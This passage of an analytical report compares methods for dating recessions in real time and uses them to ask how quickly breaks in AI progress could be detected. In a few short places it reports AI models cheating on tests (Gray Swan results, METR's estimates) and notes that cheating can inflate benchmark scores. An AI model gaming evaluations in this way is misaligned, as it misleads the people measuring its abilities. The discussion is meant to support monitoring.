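| Peak, December 2007 | 12 | 13 | live |
| Peak, February 2020 | 4 | 5 | live |
| Trough, July 1980 | 12 | 10 | simulated |
| Trough, November 1982 | 8 | 9 | simulated |
| Trough, March 1991 | 21 | 23 | simulated |
| Trough, November 2001 | 20 | 9 | simulated |
| Trough, June 2009 | 15 | 10 | live |
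| Trough, April 2020 | 15 | 9 | live |

The rule detects peaks about as slowly as the committee does. Its one early call was for the 1980 recession. In November 1979 the rule would have declared that a recession had begun in the second quarter of that year, but by NBER's dates the economy was still expanding. The call looks like foresight only because a recession began soon afterwards.

Hamilton hoped that a mechanical rule would also remove any suspicion that politics influenced recession announcements. During the 1992 election campaign, Al Gore spoke of the worst economic performance since the Great Depression, and NBER announced only in December, after the vote, that the recession had ended in March 1991. But the GDP rule would not have declared the recession over until February 1993, which was also after the vote.

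### Chauvet and Piger's test on monthly data

GDP comes out only once a quarter, so a model that uses monthly figures might detect a recession sooner. Chauvet and Piger tested such a model in *A Comparison of the Real-Time Performance of Business Cycle Dating Methods* (2008), using four series: employment, industrial production, personal income, and manufacturing and trade sales. Their model assumes that a single hidden index of the business cycle drives all four, and that the index's average growth switches between recession and expansion. A factory strike may pull down industrial production for a month, but the model gives that drop less weight if the other three series hold up.

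Chauvet and Piger assembled the four series as the government had first published them and worked out, month by month, what an analyst would have concluded from them between 1976 and 2006. For comparison, they ran a simpler algorithm that makes no assumption about regimes. Both methods found all eight US turning points in the period and raised no false alarms.

The model recognised troughs about 8 months sooner than NBER announced them, but it recognised peaks about 6 to 10 months after they occurred, on average no sooner than NBER. This difference probably has more to do with NBER's committee than with the model. NBER took 8 to 21 months to announce those four troughs but only 5 to 9 months to announce the peaks, so a method that always took about 8 months would have beaten it at troughs and tied at peaks.

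An earlier paper by the same economists, *Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time* (Chauvet and Piger, 2003), applied a Markov-switching model to 40 years of GDP and employment data. It reported that the model identified both peaks and troughs systematically faster than the NBER, with few false positives. The later test found no false positives and no speed advantage at peaks. The two papers used different data and periods, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in results fits the usual trade-off between speed and false alarms.

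The 2008 model avoided false alarms by declaring a recession only when the probability is above 80 percent for three consecutive months. It then dates the start to the first month above 50 percent. After misreading one of Chauvet's charts, Roche published a letter from her in *clarifying the recession probability indicator*. The letter explains that the rule is strict because month-to-month probabilities are very noisy and can go above 50 percent without a recession following. The series on the St. Louis Fed's website looks much cleaner because it shows smoothed probabilities, which later data have corrected. Someone who judges the model by that chart will overestimate how clear its signals were at the time.

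### The models in 2008

Several economists were already publishing or circulating results from Markov-switching models when the recession began in December 2007, so it tested the models before anyone knew the outcome.

Hamilton's GDP rule was among the last to signal the recession. The GDP figures available in late 2008 showed a slight fall in the last quarter of 2007, growth of 0.9 and 2.8 percent in the first two quarters of 2008, and then another slight fall. In October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the rule gave a recession probability of 46.9 percent. The probability jumped to 88.4 percent only in January 2009, when the government reported that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.9 percent in the final quarter of 2008. The rule then dated the start of the recession to the last quarter of 2007, the same quarter NBER had chosen a month earlier.

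The rule therefore identified the correct date, but thirteen months late. Hamilton defends the 46.9 percent figure as the correct reading of the GDP data at the time, and the formula supports this, since two quarters of growth are hard to reconcile with a recession. But he concedes that by January 2009 everyone already knew a severe downturn was under way.

Piger's monthly model was quicker but much less steady. He had posted its results online almost every month since August 2006. The model's recession probability first passed 50 percent in his report of 1 November 2008, which covered August. It rose to 99.2 percent with the September data. Econbrowser's *It's official* (2008) noted that month that Piger's index and a similar one by Chauvet both stood at 99 percent, while the GDP rule had still not triggered. Then the October data showed industrial production and personal income growing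 again, and the probability for the latest month fell to 16.1 percent. Anyone relying on that figure would have thought the recession was probably over, but it lasted eight more months.

The three-month rule handled this better than the single reading did. The October data also led the model to revise its estimates for July, August and September, and all three were now above 80 percent. On 1 January 2009 the rule would have announced that a recession had started in February 2008. It would have done so while the same model was suggesting that the recession might already have ended. (Piger missed that month's posting because of the holidays and other commitments.)

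Small differences between models changed the date of detection by months. Chauvet ran her model separately with two measures of employment. Using employers' payroll figures, she announced in April 2008 that a recession had started in December 2007. With the government's household survey, the model would have sent that signal in August. Jeremy Nalewaik, an economist at the Federal Reserve, combined GDP with gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up what people earn from it. By September 2008, his model gave a strong recession signal for the three quarters from late 2007, but it had been less reliable than GDP alone for some earlier recessions.

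The most confident early call came from a model of employment in 48 US states that Hamilton built with Michael Owyang. On 3 April 2008, Hamilton published its conclusion that the country was, with virtual certainty, in a national recession. He was right, but he says he would not trust the model next time. It attributes all the common movement in the states' employment to the recession regimes and treats the rest as independent. The certainty came from this assumption, which makes 48 closely related series count as 48 separate pieces of evidence. In September 2008, he published a 95 percent recession probability from a three-regime model of unemployment. That model also worries him because unemployment behaves differently as the workforce changes.

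These models did better than the consensus forecasts and the yield-curve formula. But an observer in April 2008 could not have known that the state employment model deserved more attention than the GDP rule, which had the better record in simulations.

### The live record since then

In the second quarter of 2020, early in the pandemic, US output fell at an annual rate of 32.9 percent, four times as large a drop as any other since quarterly records began in 1947. The recession was easy to recognise, and the GDP rule put its probability at 97.1 percent. Until then, Hamilton had re-estimated the model's two regimes after every GDP report. Econbrowser's *Record-breaking drop in GDP* (2020) explains that re-estimating them again would have put that quarter in a regime of its own, and ordinary recessions would then have looked more like expansions than like the new regime. Hamilton avoided this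 by freezing the model's parameters, and he has kept them frozen since.

That fix was sensible, but someone had to notice the problem and overrule the usual procedure. The rule detected the start of the recession on 30 July 2020, seven weeks after NBER announced it, and detected the end in January 2021, almost six months before NBER announced it.

The rule avoided a false alarm in 2022, when US output fell for two quarters in a row and many people concluded that a recession had begun. Econbrowser (2022) reported that the index had risen to 37.4 percent, below the 65 percent needed to call a recession, and pointed out that unemployment was still only 3.6 percent. In September 2024 Jeffrey Frankel, a former member of the NBER committee, wrote that revised data confirmed there had been no recession in 2022.

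The rule has called no recession since 2020, and Hamilton and Chinn's blog Econbrowser gives its reading for the second quarter of 2026 as 3.5 percent. In more than twenty years of live use, it has identified both recessions and raised no false alarms. That is a better record than any year-ahead forecast in the previous section has, but two recessions are a very small sample, and NBER announced both before the rule identified them.

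### What simulated tests leave out

Even in a simulation on real-time data, the researcher knows how history turned out. Chauvet and Piger could choose their four series and 80 percent cut-off knowing when the recessions had occurred, even if they did not deliberately fit the rule to those dates. Models that fail such a test are also less likely to appear in a journal.

The euro-area model of Maximo Camacho, Gabriel Perez-Quiros and Pilar Poncela shows why this is a concern. It combines quarterly GDP and employment with monthly indicators such as retail sales and business surveys, and updates with each new figure. In a simulation using only the data available on each day, its recession probability rises from 3.8 percent on 24 June 2008 to 98.1 percent on 24 July. It stays above 69 percent until April 2009, when it drops to 6 percent. Hamilton calls the approach extremely promising, and the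 simulated signal is sharper than that of any live model that year. But the model's designers ran the simulation after the recession, and Hamilton warns that a model with so many estimated parameters may do worse on new data. Piger's live index also moved by more than 80 points in a month, but in the wrong direction.

Chauvet and Piger's rule allows a more direct comparison. In simulation, it identified peaks six to ten months after they occurred, but in its first live recession it took about twelve and a half months. The simulated range was therefore too narrow to plan around. One case does not prove that the simulation was too optimistic, because the 2007 recession began unusually gently and the NBER was also slow to identify the peak.

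Live use also revealed practical problems that no simulation would include, such as Piger's missed posting and the single quarter in 2020 that made Hamilton change his procedure. It held the modellers to the figures they published. Hamilton reported 46.9 percent in October 2008, when he could see that the economy was in trouble, and he could not adjust the figure later.

### What the model would need from AI data

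A Markov-switching model for AI might assume two regimes, ordinary progress and fast progress, and estimate the probability that the field had switched between them. This would help detect a trend break but add little for a very large jump, which would be obvious without a model, as the fall in output was in 2020.

The main obstacle is that the model needs past examples of each regime. The US had ten recessions between 1947 and 2004, and the 78 percent persistence figure comes from ten endings in 45 recession quarters. Even with that much history, sampling error alone leaves the figure uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. If AI progress has sped up once and never slowed again, there are no endings from which to estimate how long a fast regime lasts. If the next change is unlike any before it, the model has no regime that describes it.

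The measurements would also have to be regular, comparable over time and reasonably precise. Recognizing a change of regime in the economy takes most of a year, even though average growth in the two regimes differs by 5.7 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations. AI developers release models at irregular intervals, and researchers replace tests that have become too easy. A single result can also be imprecise. The top of the range around METR's time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more than four times the bottom. Averaging many benchmarks would reduce the noise, but treating them as independent would repeat the mistake of treating the 48 states as independent, since the same underlying improvement can raise dozens of scores at once.

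The Markov-switching model fits AI propensities less well than AI capabilities. The formula improves on a single observation only because this quarter's regime helps predict the next quarter's. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. If behaviour varies that much between AI models, earlier models' results are little help in predicting the next one's behaviour, and the analyst has to judge each model by its own tests.

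An analyst could still run the formula with assumed values instead of estimated ones, but how quickly it detected a change would then depend heavily on the assumptions. In the earlier example, an expansion had a 5 percent chance of ending each quarter, and three average recession quarters raised the probability of recession to 73 percent. If the assumed chance is 1 percent, the same three quarters raise that probability only to 36 percent, and it doesn't pass 65 percent until the fifth quarter.

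## Nowcasts and trigger rules in real time

Hamilton's GDP rule needs the official GDP figure, which is published after dozens of other figures for the same months, including employment, factory output and retail sales. A nowcast combines such figures into an estimate of GDP growth before the official number exists. A trigger rule is simpler and signals a recession when one or two series, usually from the labour market, cross a fixed threshold. Economists use both to recognise recessions rather than to forecast them.

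### How a nowcast works

Economic data arrive out of step. GDP is quarterly and most other series are monthly, and on a given day the latest employment figure may cover last month while the latest trade figure covers the month before. Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small published the standard way of handling this in 2008. The New York Fed's model is similar to theirs, as Siliverstovs (2021) explains in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*. It assumes that a few common factors, hidden variables that represent the general state of the economy, drive all the series. With one factor, the equation is

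series *i* in month *t* = λᵢ × factor in month *t* + noise specific to series *i*

where λᵢ measures how strongly the series responds to the factor. Because the factor links all the series, the model can predict each figure before its release, including GDP. When a figure comes out, only the surprise in it moves the nowcast:

change in nowcast = sum of weightᵢ × (published figureᵢ − predicted figureᵢ)

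A bad factory survey doesn't change the nowcast if the model predicted one just as bad. A result that differs from the prediction changes the nowcast more if the series follows GDP closely or appears early, when little else is known about the quarter. In the week to 7 July 2023, the New York Fed's nowcast fell by 0.6 percentage points because manufacturing surveys and trade figures were worse than predicted. The Atlanta Fed's model, GDPNow, instead estimates the components of GDP, such as consumer spending and investment, and adds them up.

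### Accuracy in expansions and recessions

Siliverstovs compared the New York Fed's weekly nowcasts for 2002 to mid-2020 with a simple benchmark that predicts growth will equal its average since 1970. The table shows how much larger or smaller the nowcasts' mean squared error was than the benchmark's.

| Nowcast made | Expansions only | With the 2007–09 recession | With 2020 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
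| 20 weeks before the GDP release | 72% larger | 17% larger | 5% smaller |
| 10 weeks before | 28% larger | 31% smaller | 82% smaller |
| Week of the release | 2% smaller | 55% smaller | 69% smaller |

Twenty weeks before the release, or about three weeks before the quarter began, the nowcast did worse than the historical average, and a single quarter, the second of 2020, was enough to reverse the ranking. In expansions, the nowcast matched the average only in the last four weeks before the release, when the quarter was over or nearly over.

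In recessions, the nowcast's squared error was about 90 percent lower than the benchmark's, but a benchmark that always predicts normal growth is easy to beat in a slump. The nowcast's errors were still larger in recessions than in expansions, except in the last three weeks before each release in 2007–09, when they were about the same.

Other models show the same pattern. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2019) describes a test by Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter that covered 1992 to 2010. During expansions, neither the sophisticated models nor the professional forecasters beat an equation that used only the last two values of GDP growth. Siliverstovs then re-examined a model with twelve monthly indicators, which had looked up to 22 percent more accurate than that equation over 107 quarters, and found that most of the advantage came from the 14 quarters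 in recession.

A nowcast is most useful around turning points, when people need it, but its overall score depends on very few quarters. Someone who tested a nowcast of AI progress only in years of steady improvement would probably conclude that it was no better than extending the trend.

The New York Fed launched its model in April 2016 and reconstructed nowcasts for earlier dates, so 2020 was the first recession it nowcast in real time. At the beginning of March 2020, the nowcast for the second quarter showed no sign of a severe downturn. It turned strongly negative only from mid-April, when restrictions had already closed much of the economy. In May it came very close to the government's second estimate, a fall in GDP at an annual rate of 31.7 percent. It then moved away from that figure, and the nowcasts made 7 to 12 weeks before the release were more accurate than the final ones. The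 monthly data were by then recovering from a very low level, which probably raised the model's estimate for the whole quarter.

Extreme swings in the data during the pandemic also made the New York Fed's model difficult to estimate, according to *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023). The New York Fed suspended publication in September 2021 and relaunched a rebuilt version in 2023. Hamilton had dealt with the same problem by freezing his model's parameters.

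### Whether financial conditions give early warning

Growth-at-risk is an attempt to look a few quarters ahead. Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Giannone set it out in a 2019 paper, *Vulnerable Growth*. An ordinary forecast gives the growth rate that the forecaster expects. Growth-at-risk gives a bad case, such as the rate that growth has only a 5 percent chance of falling below. The method fits a separate equation for each percentile *q* of future growth:

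percentile *q* of future growth = a_q + b_q × current growth + c_q × financial conditions

Adrian and his co-authors measured financial conditions with an index of how hard and expensive it is to borrow. They found that tighter conditions considerably reduced the lower percentiles of predicted growth and left the upper ones almost unchanged. If that is right, the risk of a deep recession can rise while the central forecast stays near normal.

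Reichlin, who had developed nowcasting with Giannone, disagreed. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), she and three co-authors reported that they could estimate little about future growth beyond its average, and that no predictor they tried gave robust advance warning of bad outcomes.

The critics have the better case on timing. Fifty years of quarterly data contain only about ten quarters in the worst 5 percent, and those cluster in a handful of recessions. Some financial indicators missed the 1990 recession, and the yield curve gave a false alarm in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Assessing Recession Risks with State-Level Data* (2026) shows that the credit spread, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, rose from 1.5 to above 3 percent during the pandemic. The rise gave no advance warning, but this doesn't refute the theory, since lenders could hardly have anticipated a virus. Tight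 financial conditions may show that an economy is fragile, but not when, or whether, a recession will follow.

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best-known trigger rule in 2019, as a way to start payments to households automatically in a recession. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* gives the exact definition. Let *ū* be the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. Then

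reading = ū now − lowest ū of the previous 12 months

and the rule signals the start of a recession when the reading is 0.50 percentage points or more. If the lowest three-month average in the past year was 3.6 percent, the rule triggers when the average reaches 4.1 percent.

The rule is easy to compute and uses data that the government barely revises. It is also fairly quick. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, cites a comparison in which the rule detected past recessions an average of 2.7 months after they began, and seven months after in the slowest case.

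The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 2024. Its real-time reading rose from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July, but no recession followed. Axios' *America's recession indicators are more busted than ever* (2024) reported that July that many other indicators had also triggered without a downturn, and suggested that the pandemic economy's odd course was to blame. Sahm has warned that immigration swings can distort her rule, because new arrivals looking for work raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job.

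The rule came close to triggering again in November 2025, when Sahm's series stood at 0.43. The series has no value for October because a government shutdown stopped the household survey. The reading fell to 0.27 by February 2026.

A shrinking workforce can cause the opposite error. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because the workforce shrank by about 178,000. One month of small losses is not a recession, and one economist called the report "awesomely strong". But if a recession began while people were leaving the workforce, a rule based on unemployment alone could be slow to show it.

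### Michaillat's recession classifiers

At the start of a recession, unemployment rises and job vacancies fall. The two figures come from separate surveys, so a rule that requires both to move should be less prone to noise than a rule that uses only one. In *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, Michaillat (2025) used a computer to search for the best such rule.

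The search generated millions of classifiers. Each smooths and combines unemployment and vacancies differently and signals a recession when the result crosses its own threshold. Michaillat kept only the "perfect" classifiers, more than two million of them, which identified all 15 US recessions from 1929 to 2021 with no false alarms. From these he chose seven that offered the best trade-off between an early signal and a consistent delay. On average, they signalled a recession 2.2 months after it began, with a standard deviation of 1.9 months.

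Applied to data for May 2025, this group gave a 71 percent probability that the US was in recession. That figure is the share of classifiers that had triggered, five of seven, according to Michaillat's *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, a July 2025 article on Econbrowser. It measures agreement among rules built from the same two series, rather than how often such signals have proved correct.

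The result also depended on where the training data stopped. Classifiers trained on data up to 2004 gave a recession probability of 58 percent for May 2025, compared with 83 percent for those trained up to 1984 and 25 percent for those trained up to 1964. The classifiers trained up to 1984 had detected all four recessions between 1985 and 2021, with an average delay of 1.2 months and no false alarms.

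NBER has not dated any recession since 2020. It has announced every peak since 1980 within twelve months, and more than eighteen months have passed since May 2025, so it is now unlikely to announce a peak from that month or earlier. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) lists a positive yield spread, a Sahm reading of zero, and unemployment and jobless claims at their lowest in a year. Furno and Giannone, in *Recession Probability for the United States, Median Estimate*, put the chance of recession in July 2026 at about 0.05 percent, and Chauvet and Piger's Markov-switching model gave 0.6 percent for June.

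Michaillat had written in the 2025 article that if the alarm proved false, he would retrain the algorithm, and economists would learn that recessions are harder to detect from labour data than they had thought. In his October 2026 paper, he accepts that the alarm was false and changes the method. Each classifier now has two thresholds. The recession probability becomes positive at the lower one (an early warning) and reaches 100 percent at the upper one (a final warning). To choose among perfect classifiers, the algorithm tests 34 selection methods on past episodes left out of the training data.

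He then simulated the signals this procedure would have given since 1978, choosing the classifiers for each test period using only data up to its start. The table shows months from the start of each recession, which he dates to the month after the peak, so NBER's delays are one month shorter than in the earlier table.

| Recession began | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
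| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The algorithm did well in 2008, when its recession probability became positive in April and reached 100 percent in August, five months before Hamilton's GDP rule called the recession. But the simulation makes warnings look slightly earlier than they would be in practice, because it dates each one to the month the data cover, and the government publishes those data in the first week of the next month. The average lead of final warnings over NBER is therefore shorter than the simulated 1.5 months. Michaillat also concedes that the test is only partly blind: "of course I had seen the full history of the data".

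The simulated algorithm still raised the false alarm. Its probability rose above zero in October 2023 and reached 100 percent in July 2024. The algorithm had chosen the classifier responsible at every retraining since 1995, and that classifier had detected three recessions in a row.

Adding the slowdown to the training data eliminated about a third of the perfect classifiers, leaving 1,028 of 1,521. The classifier that the algorithm now selects gives a recession probability of 0 percent for 2023–24 and for every month of 2026 up to August. The 2023–24 result is unsurprising, because Michaillat trained the classifier on data that labeled the period as not a recession. The classifier's two thresholds are 0.47 and 0.53 percentage points. The slowdown peaked at 0.47, and 0.53 is the highest threshold that still detects every recession. Only 0.06 points therefore separate the mildest recession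 on record from a false alarm, and the next slowdown could easily be misclassified.

Of the 34 ways to choose a classifier, the seven that relied only on early warnings in past data came last. They favoured sensitive rules, which did badly in the 2023–24 slowdown. Economists usually design recession rules by looking for the fastest signal in past data, so this result counts against that practice as well as Michaillat's first version.

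### How 137,457 rules can all be perfect

In *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, Sikand and Zhang (2026) applied Michaillat's 2025 method to GDP figures as first published. They built 4,356 indicators of how far GDP had fallen from its recent peak and tried each with 2,500 thresholds, for a total of 10.9 million candidate rules. Of these, 137,457 identified all 12 recessions between 1947 and 2021 with no false alarms.

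The evidence for these 137,457 perfect rules consists of 12 recessions and the expansions between them. Most of the rules are near copies of one another. If a threshold of 0.0015 works, 0.0016 may work too, and it counts as another perfect rule. Each indicator has about 32 perfect rules on average. If Sikand and Zhang had tried thresholds half as far apart, they would have found roughly twice as many without learning anything more about recessions.

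Twelve successes are also limited evidence that a rule is reliable. If an economist fixed a single rule in advance and it then caught 12 recessions out of 12, its true miss rate could still be 22 percent, because a rule that catches 78 percent of recessions has about a 5 percent chance of catching twelve in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A rule chosen from millions because it had made no mistakes deserves less trust. Some of the rules with perfect records will have fitted the past partly by luck, and the past data can't show which ones, since they all have the same score.

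Sikand and Zhang narrowed the candidate rules to two, which signalled recessions an average of 3.04 months after they began. They report that in all 12 recessions the estimated probability rose before the official start and reached 100 percent at the onset. Nobody could have seen that at the time, because the formula estimates when a recession began by working backwards from the later signal.

Their rules have one good result outside the training period. They gave a recession probability of almost zero throughout 2022–2025, when the Sahm rule and Michaillat's classifiers gave false alarms. GDP may have been the better guide in those years. But there was no recession in that period, so it tested only for false alarms, and a rule that never triggered would have passed too.

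The same caution applies to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), which trained Michaillat's 2025 algorithm on 11 Japanese recessions and reports an average delay of 0.06 months, or about two days. Early and late signals cancel out in that average (the standard deviation is 2.72 months), and it was calculated from the same recessions used to choose the rules. Michaillat's own figures suggest how much testing on the training data can shorten the measured delay. His current classifier reaches certainty 2.8 months into the recessions since 1978, all of which were in its training data. In the simulation, where the algorithm had not yet been trained on each recession, the figure was 4.8 months.

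### What a nowcast of AI progress could use

A nowcast of AI capability would need a target that, like GDP, matters but is measured late. METR's time horizon is a candidate, because evaluators have to test a model on many long tasks to estimate it. Quicker measurements would play the role that monthly indicators play in a GDP nowcast. A developer can run short automated tests every day. It can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model it saves during training, long before the model is finished. After release, usage data could show the length of the tasks people give the model and how often they have to correct its work.

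The nowcast would update as a GDP nowcast does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it predicts a score of 60 percent for a new checkpoint on a set of coding tasks, and the checkpoint scores 68. If each extra point has gone with a 2 percent longer time horizon in earlier models, the estimated horizon rises by 16 percent.

Estimating that 2 percent is the difficult part, because each major AI model adds only one value of the target, while the New York Fed can draw on decades of monthly data. With dozens of quick tests and perhaps a dozen past models, an analyst could find thousands of formulas that fit perfectly, as Sikand and Zhang did. A nowcast with one or two factors, and with weights published before the next model is tested, would be easier to trust.

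AI developers do have two advantages over economists. They can repeat a test on the same checkpoint to average out noise, whereas economists cannot rerun a quarter. They can also recognise a change before most of its effects arrive. A recession does damage from its first month, so a signal two months after the onset comes late, but a jump detected in a checkpoint may be weeks or months away from public release. That gap would give users and governments a positive lead time, provided the developer runs the right tests and shares the results. Outsiders with only public tests and usage data would learn of the jump at release or afterwards, by which time the company's own staff may already be using the model.

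The nowcast would miss some changes altogether. The New York Fed's data showed no sign of the pandemic until it had begun to affect the economy, and a new training method would similarly not affect test scores until someone had trained a model with it. A common factor also captures only what the tests share, so the nowcast could miss a new ability that none of them measures. Cheating is a worse problem, because it can raise many scores at once and look like a general improvement. METR's two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the effect can be. A developer would therefore need to track cheating rates separately and check a sample of successful runs by hand before treating a surprisingly high score as progress.

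## Statistical limits on early warning

Markov-switching models and trigger rules usually signal a recession some months after it has begun. Statisticians have used the theory of quickest change detection to work out how much of such a delay is unavoidable. The theory applies to an analyst who watches a series of measurements for a change at an unknown date and wants to detect it as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms. The minimum delay depends on how informative the data are and how many false alarms the analyst will accept.

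### Page's test and Lorden's bound

The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. For each new measurement *x*, the analyst calculates

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x)]

where f₀(x) measures how common *x* is before the change and f₁(x) how common it is afterwards. The result is positive if *x* fits the new behaviour better than the old. The analyst then updates a running total,

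new total = max(0, old total + ℓ(x))

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Before the change, ℓ(x) is negative on average, so the total stays near zero. After the change it is positive on average and the total climbs. Because the total can't go below zero, years of normal data do not build up a deficit that a real change would first have to cancel.

In one simulated series from Xie and colleagues, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation, a change too small to see by eye. The test raised an alarm 60 observations after the change when the threshold was 2, but with a threshold of 1 it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

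Gary Lorden put a limit on this trade-off between speed and false alarms in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he was the first to treat the problem in terms of the worst case. Let γ be the average time to a false alarm if no change ever happens. When γ is large, the worst-case average delay of any method is at least about

delay ≈ log γ ÷ D

where the logarithm is natural and D is the average of ℓ(x) after the change, or the information that each observation carries. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive reading: the analyst needs log γ units of evidence before raising the alarm, and each observation supplies D units on average. Page's test reaches this limit when γ is large, so a cleverer method applied to the same data can't do much better.

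### The minimum delay for recessions

If a change moves only the average and leaves the spread alone, and the data follow a bell curve, then

D = (change in average ÷ spread)² ÷ 2

Average US growth differs by 5.7 points between recessions and expansions, with a spread of 3.4 points, so each quarter's GDP figure provides about 1.4 units of information for telling them apart. An analyst who accepts one false alarm per 100 quarters needs log 100, or about 4.6 units, so detecting a turning point takes about 3.3 quarters.

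This approximate illustration assumes that the analyst knows both averages and that each quarter's deviation is independent of the last. The formula slightly overstates the minimum when γ is as small as 100, because a more exact version in Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, subtracts a constant. In practice, publication lags and data revisions add to the delay.

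Even so, 3.3 quarters is close to the delays of Hamilton's GDP rule, which suggests the rule is slow mainly because GDP is a noisy, quarterly series. Rules based on unemployment and vacancies were faster because they used different data, and each set of data has its own limit.

The figure is also an average, and a recession that starts gently takes longer to detect. With these growth rates, each quarter adds 0.49 × (1.65 − growth) to the running total. If the two slight falls are counted as zero growth, the GDP figures Hamilton had for the five quarters from late 2007 bring the total to only about 4.2 by the end of 2008, still short of 4.6.

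Reducing false alarms from one per 100 quarters to one per 1,000 adds only about 1.6 quarters to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. The size of the change has a much larger effect. If growth in the two regimes differed by half as much, the delay would be four times as long, or about 13 quarters. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves more generally that a method can detect any fixed change in the average in a time that grows with log γ, but that smaller changes take longer to detect.

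### The minimum delay for a trend break in AI

A trend break is harder to detect than a recession because the series moves away from its old path gradually. Liang and colleagues extended the theory to changes that grow over time, such as a new wave of infections in a pandemic. The minimum detection delay is roughly the time it takes for the expected information from each measurement after the change to add up to log γ.

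Suppose that the time horizon of the best AI models has been doubling every 7 months and starts doubling every 4. Someone measures it once a month, with an error of half a doubling. (METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies an error of about that size, if it is a 95 percent interval.) Each month the time horizon grows by 1/4 of a doubling instead of 1/7, so it rises another 0.107 doublings above the old trend.

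| Months after the break | Distance above old trend (doublings) | Information from that month | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 2.09 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 1.47 | 4.68 |

The total passes 4.6 in the eighth month, when the best model's time horizon is about 1.8 times what the old trend implies. This illustration is also approximate. A threshold of 4.6 allows one false alarm per 100 monthly measurements, or about one every eight years. To match the 25 years between false alarms in the recession example, the analyst would need nine months of data. With twice the measurement error, the delay is 13 months instead of eight.

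Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, report much faster detection. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. When noise was moderate and the speedup affected every model, their method detected the change within two to three months. But it found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. Most of the extra speed probably comes from accepting so many false alarms, and they recommend the method only for flagging cases that need further investigation.

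Simulations by Ho and colleagues partly agree with the formula. For a trend break, the minimum detection delay grows with the two-thirds power of the measurement error, so an eightfold increase in error should make the delay four times as long. When they increased the noise eightfold, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. The formula also implies that analysts would detect larger accelerations considerably sooner, but the size of the acceleration made little difference in the simulations.

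After detecting a break, an analyst still has to estimate when it happened and how fast the new trend is. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures AI systems' judgement about research experiments, looks for breaks by fitting separate lines before and after each possible date. Each side must contain at least three models, so the method cannot find a break until three models have been released after it. For one measure, the best-fitting break was in December 2025. The interval for the new doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months when the analysts treated that date as certain, and wider when they allowed for uncertainty about it.

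### Jumps and changes in behaviour

A jump can be obvious from the first measurement. With the same error of half a doubling, a single model about one and a half doublings above trend, or nearly eleven months of progress at the old rate, provides 4.6 units of information. For changes like this, Page's test has little advantage over the older Shewhart chart, which compares each observation separately with a limit. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart has the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens.

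Even detecting a jump immediately gives no advance notice. In this theory, the measurements before a change look the same whether or not one is coming, so any alarm before the change is a false alarm.

Changes in propensity may be quick to detect if there are many observations. Suppose an AI system cheats in 1 percent of its runs, and an update raises the rate to 4 percent. Each run carries about 0.026 units of information, so an analyst who accepts one false alarm per million runs would need about 530 runs to detect the change. A widely used system might complete that many in minutes. This assumes that the analyst can tell which runs involved cheating. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the theory on an even shorter timescale, to detect when a language model starts making things up. It estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) carries about 3.5 units of information,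 so the minimum delay is little more than one token if one false alarm per 100 tokens is acceptable.

### Where AI measurements break the assumptions

Lorden's bound assumes that the analyst knows how the series behaved before the change, but researchers disagree about the existing trend in AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons and projects that capabilities will plateau in the near future. On that view, continued exponential growth would be a departure from the trend. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses METR data through May 2026 and doesn't dispute that growth has been exponential. That counts against an early plateau, but a few dozen models are too few to show which curve is right over a longer period.

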